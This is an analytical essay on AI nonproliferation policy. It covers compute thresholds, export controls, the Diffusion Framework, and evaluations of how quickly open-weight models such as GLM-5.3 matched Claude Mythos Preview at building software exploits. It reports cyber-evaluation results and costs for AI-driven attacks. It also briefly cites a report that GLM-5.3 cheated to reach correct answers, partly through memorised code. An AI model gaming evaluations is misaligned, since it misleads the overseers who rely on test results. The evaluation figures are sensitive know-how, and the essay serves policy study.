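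The proposed treaty would try to stop AI methods from improving. It would prohibit research that dramatically reduces the compute needed for advanced general-purpose AI, along with the design of more efficient AI chips, and it would forbid people to fund, teach or publish prohibited work. The proposal presents the ban as enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. A single leaked advance could still sharply reduce the size of a safe cluster. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the 3x annual rate, and another invention of that size would shrink the safe cluster from 16 chips to about two.

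The treaty also lets officials lower the cap. A technical body would examine the permitted medium-sized runs, partly to learn how fast methods were improving despite the ban, and its head could tighten the thresholds immediately in an emergency. An emergency change would lapse after thirty days unless the council of governments approved it, and the US and China would each have a veto. So the cap can fall as training becomes more efficient, but only as long as both governments keep agreeing to stricter rules for themselves. The paper cites the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical caps. That limit could stay fixed because a kiloton measures destructive power directly, which a count of training operations does not.

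Models that already exist are a separate difficulty. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP. Many of them are now open-weight, and Scher and colleagues concede that no government can stop people from using those. They rely on the post-training limit to prevent large improvements. The limit would have stopped the stranger who improved Heron with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is eight times the limit and would have taken over a year and a half on 16 H100s. It does less to prevent improvements to smaller models. One per cent of the rough 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP estimated earlier for GLM-5.3's base model is 6.5 × 10^22, which the same 16 chips could perform in about seven weeks. The treaty would require approval for that run, but nobody would be monitoring the chips.

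Verification is unfinished as well. The draft relies at first on inspectors with physical access to the chips, because tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips is probably two to five years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that international proposals also depend on unfinished technology, since they assume on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of compliance that "do not yet exist at governance grade". Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will to sign.

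### Bombs that need less uranium every year

Both proposals borrow heavily from nuclear arms control, which depends on a scarce material. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, and the amount needed has not fallen sharply as physics has advanced. The International Atomic Energy Agency can therefore concentrate on known sites, and it monitors over 700 declared facilities with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it.

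Toner's thought experiment removes the scarcity. In a made-up but plausible version, a bomb needs five tonnes of natural uranium today, and the requirement falls tenfold each year. Inspectors begin by watching mines and enrichment plants. After one year, a bomb needs 500 kilograms, so they have to account for every drum or two that leaves a mine. After three years it needs five kilograms, which fits in a coat pocket. After six it needs five grams, about as much as a cubic metre of ordinary soil contains, so inspectors would have to monitor anyone with a garden. If the requirement fell threefold each year instead, it would reach five grams in twelve or thirteen years.

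Inspectors of AI chips also start with only a few companies to monitor. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come from one Dutch firm, ASML. Having so few suppliers lets governments count new chips, but it doesn't help with chips that people already own. As the number of chips needed to reach the fixed level falls, more of those owners will have enough.

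The same growth affects the other two pillars. Information security has to cover a handful of companies at first, then each new developer, in any country, that can train a model above the level. A ban on releasing weights has to bind all of them. Identity checks have to extend from companies that sell access to closed models to anyone who rents out computers on which a customer could run a downloaded model. MIRI's research ban is meant to stop the number of regulated actors from growing, but it also adds AI researchers to them.

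### Is the price too high?

Toner expects a serious attempt at indefinite nonproliferation to be ineffective and damaging to freedom. Both problems get worse as more people become able to build a dangerous AI system, because the government has to watch more people and is more likely to miss someone.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan develop the liberty side of this objection. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. The more extraordinary an intervention is, the stronger the justification it needs. By this test MIRI's research ban would need a very strong one, since it would punish people for publishing a training method because somebody else might misuse it,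 although a treaty that legislatures ratified would follow normal procedure. Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip export controls as modest, and see some value in testing before release because it gives defenders time.

They worry most about escalation. An AI regime would erode constantly, whereas governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years. Each leak would be an argument for stronger powers, first over open-weight releases, then over access to closed models, then over what researchers may share. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software, which now protects online banking and shopping, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the rules. They also call nonproliferation brittle, because one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it, and a society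 that had relied on it would have built few other defences.

Supporters of control reply that, as Toner grants, one successful attack may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues add that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may permanently favour the attacker. They also warn that even where defenders eventually win, as might happen in computer security, attackers could have capable models before anyone has repaired the critical systems. Finally, they argue that inspections threaten freedom less than continuing without a halt, which might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

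The catastrophe argument justifies a very burdensome regime if it works. It doesn't answer the objection that this regime would become less effective every year, since a catastrophe in the fifth year is as bad as one in the first. It also doesn't show where to intervene. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not an AI model was involved. Supporters of control have the stronger argument on speed, because such defences take time to build. Toner concedes that her own approach might also fail if AI advances very fast.

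The other reply is that a ban of a few years may be enough. Toner believes many advocates have in mind a short delay of a year or two for open releases, which she would also support. Whether a short ban is much less intrusive depends on the rate in the table. With a 3x yearly fall and no research ban, governments running a two-year halt would end up tracking pairs of H100s, which is demanding but conceivable. With a 10x fall, they would have to track home computers before the two years were over. Scher and colleagues think a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and they plan for one that could last decades. Even at 3x, the safe cluster after five years is about a fifteenth of one H100, less computing power than most consumer PCs have, so a halt of that length would need the research ban.

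## How would a regime restrict only the moving frontier?

A government that restricts only the frontier has to watch only the few developers with the largest budgets, because each year it stops covering whatever has become cheap to train. If it instead held everyone below a fixed level for five years, it would end up policing home computers. The drawback of restricting only the frontier is that the government stops restricting each dangerous ability once the frontier has moved far enough past it. How soon that happens depends on where the regulator sets the threshold and on whether anyone outside the leading companies knows where the frontier is.

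### One review, step by step

Kumar and Manning sketch how a regulator could run such a rule. On a review date, the regulator notes the largest model in existence. Over the next three months, any newly trained model that exceeds that one, or falls within a set window below it, is subject to extra requirements, such as reporting. Kumar and Manning measure the window in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training compute and study values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the largest model took M operations to train and the window is d, the threshold is M/10^d operations.

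Suppose a review falls on 1 October and the largest run is the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The half-order window sets the threshold at 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the one-order window at 5 × 10^25 and the widest window at 1.6 × 10^25. By the end of December, four developers have each finished a model, using 2 × 10^25, 8 × 10^25 (Heron's size), 2 × 10^26 and 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The half-order window covers the two largest models, the one-order window also covers the one of Heron's size, and the widest window covers all four.

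At the January review M is 9 × 10^26, so the lines move up to 2.8 × 10^26, 9 × 10^25 and 2.8 × 10^25. A new model of Heron's size now falls outside the one-order window, only because another developer has used more compute.

Reviews have to be frequent. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it grows by about half in three months, which is a tolerable error. Its growth over a full year, 0.7 orders of magnitude, exceeds the width of the narrowest window.

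### Fixed lines and moving lines to 2028

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models fixed and frontier-tracking thresholds would cover. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in parentheses. The counts for fixed thresholds include every model released by the end of the year, while those for frontier-tracking thresholds include only models new in that year.

| Line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
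|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within 0.5 orders of magnitude, new | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| Within 1 order of magnitude, new | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
| Within 1.5 orders of magnitude, new | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |

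It is fairer to compare the thresholds by how many new models each would cover. Subtracting the 2027 median from the 2028 median suggests that the 10^25 threshold would gain about 48 models in 2028 and the 10^26 threshold about 34, compared with 15 for the one-order window.

To get these numbers, Kumar and Manning first project the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assume that 40% of it goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern in 296 notable models that Epoch AI recorded from 2017 to 2023. Each tenfold size class of models received roughly ten times as much total compute as the class below it, so about 90% went to models within one order of magnitude of the year's largest. They draw the largest model's share of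 training compute at random, between 5% and 50%, and fill each size class with models until its compute runs out. They run this simulation 1,000 times.

The number of models above a frontier-tracking threshold doesn't depend on total compute, which cancels out. Let s be the largest run's share of the year's training compute. A typical model in the top order of magnitude uses about 0.32 times as much compute as the largest, so 90% of the year's compute is enough to train about 0.9/(0.32s) models, or 2.8/s. That is nearly 60 models if s is 5% and fewer than 6 if s is 50%.

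The flat forecast is therefore close to an assumption that the largest run's share of compute will stay within its historical range. The count rises sharply when that share drops. GPT-4o, the largest model released in 2024, took only about a tenth of that year's compute, and the simulation puts 31 models within one order of magnitude of it, twice the median for later years. The actual counts from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11. All four fall within the simulated intervals, but this is weak confirmation because Kumar and Manning had fitted the simulation to data that included those years.

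A regulator could still plan around such a forecast, hiring staff for 15 new models a year and keeping some capacity in reserve for 35. The forecasts for a fixed threshold are higher and less certain. Epoch AI's list omits many obscure models, so smaller models may receive a larger share of compute than the list suggests. Under the most extreme alternative assumption that Kumar and Manning tried, the median forecast would be 359 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028.

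Even with a steady number of new models, the workload grows if covered models keep their duties permanently. The one-order window would then cover about 60 models by the end of 2028, not far below the 81 above the 10^26 line, so most of the reduction in workload comes from releasing old models from their duties. Kumar and Manning add that the choice between fixed and frontier-tracking thresholds depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

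### The supercomputers that became desktops

The United States used a moving threshold for computer exports long before anyone proposed one for AI. It restricted exports of high-performance computers partly because they help in designing nuclear weapons, and by the 1990s it expressed the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, a seller needed a licence to ship a machine above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian customer, or above 2,000 MTOPS to a military customer, in a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

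Ordinary machines soon reached those speeds. When Apple launched its Power Mac G4 in 1999, it advertised that the US government classed the desktop computer as a weapon. The White House raised the limits that year and several times afterwards. By early 2002 the limit for the same countries was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 civilian limit.

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy at the Close of the 20th Century*, offer a test of whether such a line is still worth having. It compares two levels of performance. The control limit is the performance of the most powerful machine that a government can no longer keep track of, because it is small and cheap and many dealers sell it. The danger level is the performance of the least powerful machine that can do some militarily important job that a rival couldn't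 do without it. A licence line makes sense only between the two, because a lower line can't be enforced and a higher one leaves machines that can do the important job uncontrolled. The control limit rises as ordinary machines improve, and once it exceeds the danger level of every important job, no licence line is worth having.

The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, thought officials had done only half of this comparison. Its *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) examined the 1996 increase, which rested on an earlier Stanford study led by Goodman. The study argued that machines up to certain speeds were becoming uncontrollable, but the auditors found little evidence for this. They also found that the study had not assessed what countries of concern could do with the machines, although this was part of its assignment.

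A later audit, *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), criticised the measure itself because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers to match the performance of a controlled one. A limit on single machines therefore no longer kept much computing power from anyone.

The test applies fairly directly to model weights. The control limit is the best open-weight model, because nobody can recall weights that others have downloaded. The danger level is the weakest model that gives an attacker serious help. Once an open model reaches the danger level, restricting closed models of the same ability achieves little, and the only remaining question is whether anyone could have stopped the open release.

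### Sullivan drops the sliding scale

The computer limits were part of a wider policy. Officials accepted that rivals would get better technology as long as the United States stayed a couple of generations ahead, and they raised the limits to match. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected this "sliding scale" approach and said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

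The next month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and of the equipment, parts and software for making them. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes this as a strategy of "chokepoints", points in the supply chain where the US and its allies held a large technological advantage.

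Sullivan's aim was still relative, since a lead is measured against someone else, but it calls for a fixed chip threshold. If the best permitted chip stays the same while the best American chip improves, the gap widens every year without any new decision. However, a fixed chip threshold also covers more and more of what the industry sells, much as a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models. A sliding scale relieves the resulting commercial pressure on a schedule, while under Sullivan's approach officials have to resist it indefinitely.

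### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export controls on chips to cover the models trained on them. The preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives several reasons, including US technological leadership and the danger that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction or support powerful cyber operations.

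The Framework created export category 4E091 for model weights. Companies from the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could generally move such weights without a licence, including to secure facilities in most other countries. BIS would presume that licence applications for most other recipients should be refused. The category also covered weights produced abroad on chips that fell under US export rules. The Framework restricted copying and moving the weights, but foreign customers could still use the models through the developer's own service.

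The Framework's threshold tracks the frontier because of which models it covers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the controls would "initially apply" to closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS excluded all open-weight models, as well as any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even one above 10^26. *The Parting Blow*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that BIS compared models by training operations, so the threshold would rise as developers published larger open-weight models.

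The effective threshold was therefore 10^26 operations or the compute used to train the most advanced published model, whichever was higher. Suppose a company had a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The Framework would control its weights until a developer published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The company could then send the closed model's weights anywhere.

BIS had another test for closed models that a company builds by training an open one further. It would control such a model only if the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. After the imagined release, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 operations. The stranger who gave Heron its hacking ability used 8 × 10^23, about a sixtieth of the threshold, and could have exported the result freely.

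BIS also used a moving limit for data centres. Operators in countries that were neither close allies nor under a US arms embargo could import chips up to a cap that rose each quarter. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS set the caps about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) puts the limit for one company at the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips through 2027. BIS set the caps in January 2025, so it had to guess how large frontier clusters would be in late 2027, and any error would have lengthened or shortened the 12-month lag.

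By Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's test, the line for weights followed the control limit and ignored the danger level, the omission the auditors had criticised in 1998. BIS had a defensible reason to let the line float, since licensing a closed model protects nobody when one at least as good is free to download. But the control then depended entirely on when somebody published a model that raised the line, and BIS claimed no power over publication. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that excluding open-weight models left only a narrow class of models under control and most open development outside it. The exclusion would have done little harm if the only worry had been a rival state's access to the very best systems. It is much harder to justify given the preamble's worry about non-experts making weapons.

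No one saw how the threshold would have moved, because BIS began to rescind the Framework on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS told its officers not to enforce the Framework and promised a replacement.

More recent American proposals also treat closed and open models differently. The news site Forkast reports that a 2026 federal review framework covers closed frontier models but not open-weight ones, though the administration has signalled that this could change. The newsletter Interconnects expects the government to ban or delay open models well above the level of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. It also predicts that any threshold for government review would rise over time, but far more slowly for open models than for closed ones. The gap between the two thresholds would therefore widen.

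### Who knows where the frontier is?

The worked review began with the size of the largest training run in existence, which the regulator may not know. Developers keep their training compute secret, and they finish models well before releasing them. OpenAI, for instance, already had GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 but began to release it only in September. A regulator who measured the frontier from released models that August would have underestimated it.

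Suppose the largest known run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but one company has secretly finished a run of 2 × 10^27. A window of one order of magnitude should then start at 2 × 10^26. The regulator, unaware of the secret run, starts it at 5 × 10^25, so a developer at 10^26 carries unintended duties. The more serious problem is that the regulator has not examined the secret model, which is the one the rule exists for. The rule covers that model because it exceeds the largest known one, but only its developer knows this. Kumar and Manning's forecasts don't help here, because they count only released models.

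The obvious way to locate the frontier is to require developers to report their training compute, and cloud providers could confirm some of the numbers. But if the regulator sets its threshold at a tenth of the compute used in a confidential run and publishes it, competitors can multiply by ten to learn the size of that run. The regulator could round the figure or tell each developer privately whether it is covered, but then developers could no longer work out their duties before they start training. An American agency can also compel American companies to report, but it would have to estimate what Chinese companies are doing.

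The Diffusion Framework avoided most of this problem by measuring from the best published model, which anyone can download. This is probably its best design feature. Some uncertainty remained because exporters had to compare their own models with the published ones, relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from two other government bodies. ArentFox Schiff suggests this could be difficult for them. Developers of open models also don't always publish their training compute.

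### Compute as a measure of the leader

Even a regulator with perfect information about training runs would know only who had used the most compute. BIS considered compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance (quoted by Gibson Dunn). Compute was a better proxy when nearly all of a model's ability came from pre-training.

GLM-5.3 shows the difficulty. When the largest run is 5 × 10^26 operations, even Kumar and Manning's widest window starts at 1.6 × 10^25, more than twice the rough 6.5 × 10^24 estimated earlier for GLM-5.3's base model. The window would therefore miss the hacking ability that GLM-5.3 gained in post-training. Publishing the model would not have moved the Diffusion Framework's threshold either, because GLM-5.3's training compute is far below 10^26. BIS would have kept controlling closed models above 10^26 that were no better than GLM-5.3.

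In Kumar and Manning's forecasts, widening the window by half an order of magnitude brings in about eight more models a year. A window of two orders of magnitude, the narrowest round figure that would reach GLM-5.3's base model, would cover roughly 30. The true number would be higher because Epoch AI's list is least complete among smaller models. Many of those 30 would be unremarkable models that happened to use enough compute to fall within the window.

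A compute threshold that tracks the frontier can also stop moving while models improve. In Epoch AI's list, the largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the largest of 2024 was GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25. A threshold set relative to the largest run so far would not have moved in 2024, although models kept getting better. When this happens, the threshold works like a fixed one and covers more models as smaller developers catch up.

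A regulator could instead use test scores to measure distance from the frontier, and cover every model within a set number of months or points of the best. This would identify models that are both cheap and strong, including GLM-5.3. But the regulator would need the leader's score on the same test, and outsiders may not have tested the leader's best model.

### How soon the line lets go

The time a frontier-tracking rule takes to drop a dangerous level follows from quantities that already have estimates. Suppose a model is the largest run of its day, uses C operations, and is the first with some dangerous ability. If the largest run grows G-fold each year, then after t years the line for a window of d orders of magnitude stands at C × G^t/10^d. A follower, as before, needs only C/r^t for the same ability, and can train below the line once

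t > d × ln(10) / (ln(G) + ln(r)).

With the frontier growing fivefold a year, the waits are as follows.

| Window | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 1 order of magnitude | 10 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 orders of magnitude | 15 months | 11 months | 9 months |

These periods are so short because the threshold rises while the cost of following falls. If that cost falls 10x a year, Epoch AI's best guess, a window of one order of magnitude covers a minimum-cost follower for about seven months. Open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, by the UK AI Security Institute's measure, so their developers would catch up at about the time the rule stopped applying to them.

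These figures are rough. Followers rarely train at the minimum possible cost, and those that spend more stay covered for longer. But the first model with a dangerous ability may not be the largest run of its day, and if it is smaller, its followers fall below the threshold sooner. A follower that post-trains an existing open model could fall below it immediately.

Someone who only wants to keep a lead over a rival state can accept all this. For someone worried about terrorists, a frontier-tracking rule is mainly useful as a warning. Reports from the largest developers describe what cheaper models will probably be able to do within a year or so, and defenders need that information to prepare during Toner's adaptation buffer. The government would have to keep its own list of those abilities and keep watching for them, because a developer that reaches one with a smaller training run has no duty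 to report it.

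## How long did open models take to reach the hacking ability judged dangerous?

A government that kept a list of dangerous abilities would want to know how long each one takes to spread. For hacking, a fairly clear starting point is 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and limited it to selected partners because it was so good at attacking software. Less than five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on Anthropic's tests of that skill. Some other testers place GLM-5.3 further behind Mythos Preview, and the delay ranges from under four months to about eight, depending on the ability measured.

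### What Anthropic judged dangerous

To break into a computer through its software, an attacker needs a vulnerability, which is a flaw in the software, and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described Claude Mythos Preview on the day of its announcement as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic launched Project Glasswing at the same time so that partners could use the model to secure critical software before attackers had anything similar.

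The model's ability to build attacks was a greater worry than its ability to find flaws. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a primary reason for the limited release was that, in internal tests, the model could turn flaws into components of an attack and assemble those into a complete one. A fixed-capability threshold that followed Anthropic's judgement would therefore be set at building complete exploits without human help, and a model that only finds flaws would fall below it.

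Outside evaluations largely supported Anthropic's claims. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model continued an existing trend on capture-the-flag challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, and improved significantly on simulated attacks with many steps. It was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Epoch AI pooled about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in that skill.

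OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another closed model released in April, quickly caught up with Mythos Preview. According to AISI results reported by the Korean news outlet Digital Today, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on average on the hardest set of puzzles, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Neither model could finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, at the time.

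*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's finding in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. "As good as Mythos Preview" could therefore mean at least two levels of ability, about a month apart. The April version is the better mark for a fixed threshold because Anthropic had already judged it too dangerous for general release.

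### When open models reached each mark

The delays below run from the announcement on 7 April to when outsiders could download the open models' weights. They slightly understate the full delay because Anthropic had its model for some time before announcing it.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the weights followed two weeks later, which puts the release at about 28 August. The delay after Mythos Preview was therefore about 143 days (4.7 months) to the release of the weights, or 129 days (4.2 months) to the announcement.

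| Mark | First closed model | First open-weight match | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the 32-step network attack at least once in 10 runs | Mythos Preview, April | Kimi K3, weights due 27 July | 3.6 months |
| Builds complete browser exploits about as often as Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, April | GLM-5.3, about 28 August | 4.7 months |
| Takes full control of any program in Anthropic's private exploit test | Mythos Preview, April | GLM-5.3, about 28 August | 4.7 months |
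| Equals Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, February | GLM-5.2, 16 June | 4 months |

The shortest delay in the table rests on a single success. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The best closed models finished it in 6 and 7 of their ten attempts, and by then four publicly released closed models had finished it at least once.

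Whether one success in ten is enough to worry about depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and each run is cheap. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, costs about $46. But the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a path to the goal. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert defenders, who could then block later ones. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone has given it initial access.

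Kimi K3 fell short on the measure Anthropic cared about most. ExploitBench, a benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It records how far a model gets through a series of steps ending in arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target machine. Kimi K3 reached the final step on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20. Because the benchmark gives credit for earlier steps, Kimi K3 still scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. A regulator's threshold of 30% on ExploitBench would therefore have covered Kimi K3, even though it completed none of the exploits.

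### How close did GLM-5.3 come?

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 after its release and published the results on 29 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that they had expected Mythos Preview's ability to spread to other models, and that such models "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview.

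That is 12.2% against 13.7%, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. With 410 attempts each, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so the gap is too small to show that either model is better. The real uncertainty is larger, because the 410 attempts were presumably ten tries at each of 41 flaws, and tries at the same flaw are not independent.

Anthropic's private Binary Exploitation benchmark provides weaker evidence. GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that Mythos Preview succeeded in 6%, while the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded. If GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 were equally able, there would still be about a one-in-sixteen chance that all four successes came from GLM-5.3. The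 result is more convincing because several weaker models scored zero, but four successes are too few to show how large the gap is between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also had researchers work with GLM-5.3, which in one session found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash started from flaws that were already public and built a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. These are demonstrations without a success rate, and skilled people chose the targets.

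Anthropic sells closed models and argues for tighter controls, so independent results matter here. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September, and Fasano and colleagues cite its finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On 29 October, a team at Epoch AI published a test on real software. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Japan's AI Safety Institute published tests the next day. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 had more than twice its predecessor's ability to develop exploits, which supports Z.ai's claim.

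The security research company Irregular measured weaker hacking ability than Anthropic did. Its benchmark, CyScenarioBench, consists of attacks that draw on real incidents and have several dependent stages. In Irregular's July study, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages but didn't finish any scenario. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 finished 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, which Irregular called the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular compared the result to a progression it had seen in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 was the first closed model to finish such a scenario, an open model did so about eight months later.

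Irregular also found that memorised code could affect most of these scores. When the company hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model may have spotted the changes by comparing the code with the original it remembered. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memorisation doesn't obviously favour open or closed models. But V8 is open source, and GLM-5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview, so its developers could have trained it on more of what people had since written about the 41 flaws. Some of its ExploitBench successes might therefore reflect recall. The previously unknown flaws it found with Anthropic's researchers are better evidence on this point, since nobody had written about them.

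### Why the published lags differ

Several groups have each published a single figure for how far open models trail closed ones. The figures range from three to ten months, partly because the groups measured different models on different tests.

| Study | Open model | Closed level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
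| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| AISI, network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI (2026), hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all abilities | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.3 | leading US models | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3 | closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |
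| Epoch AI, all abilities | best open models since January 2026 | closed frontier | 4 months on average |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* includes 70 short tasks. AISI rates 18 as suitable for a technical non-expert, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for a practitioner with up to ten years and 8 for an expert. Each model gets five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as the best models released four months earlier.

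On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it uses only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse here than on the short tasks, finishing below Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when it was released.

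AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months combines these two tests of GLM-5.2. Its earlier figure, 6 to 10 months, comes from internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. AISI thinks its tests may slightly understate what open models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The open models were also cheaper on tasks that both models in a comparison always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

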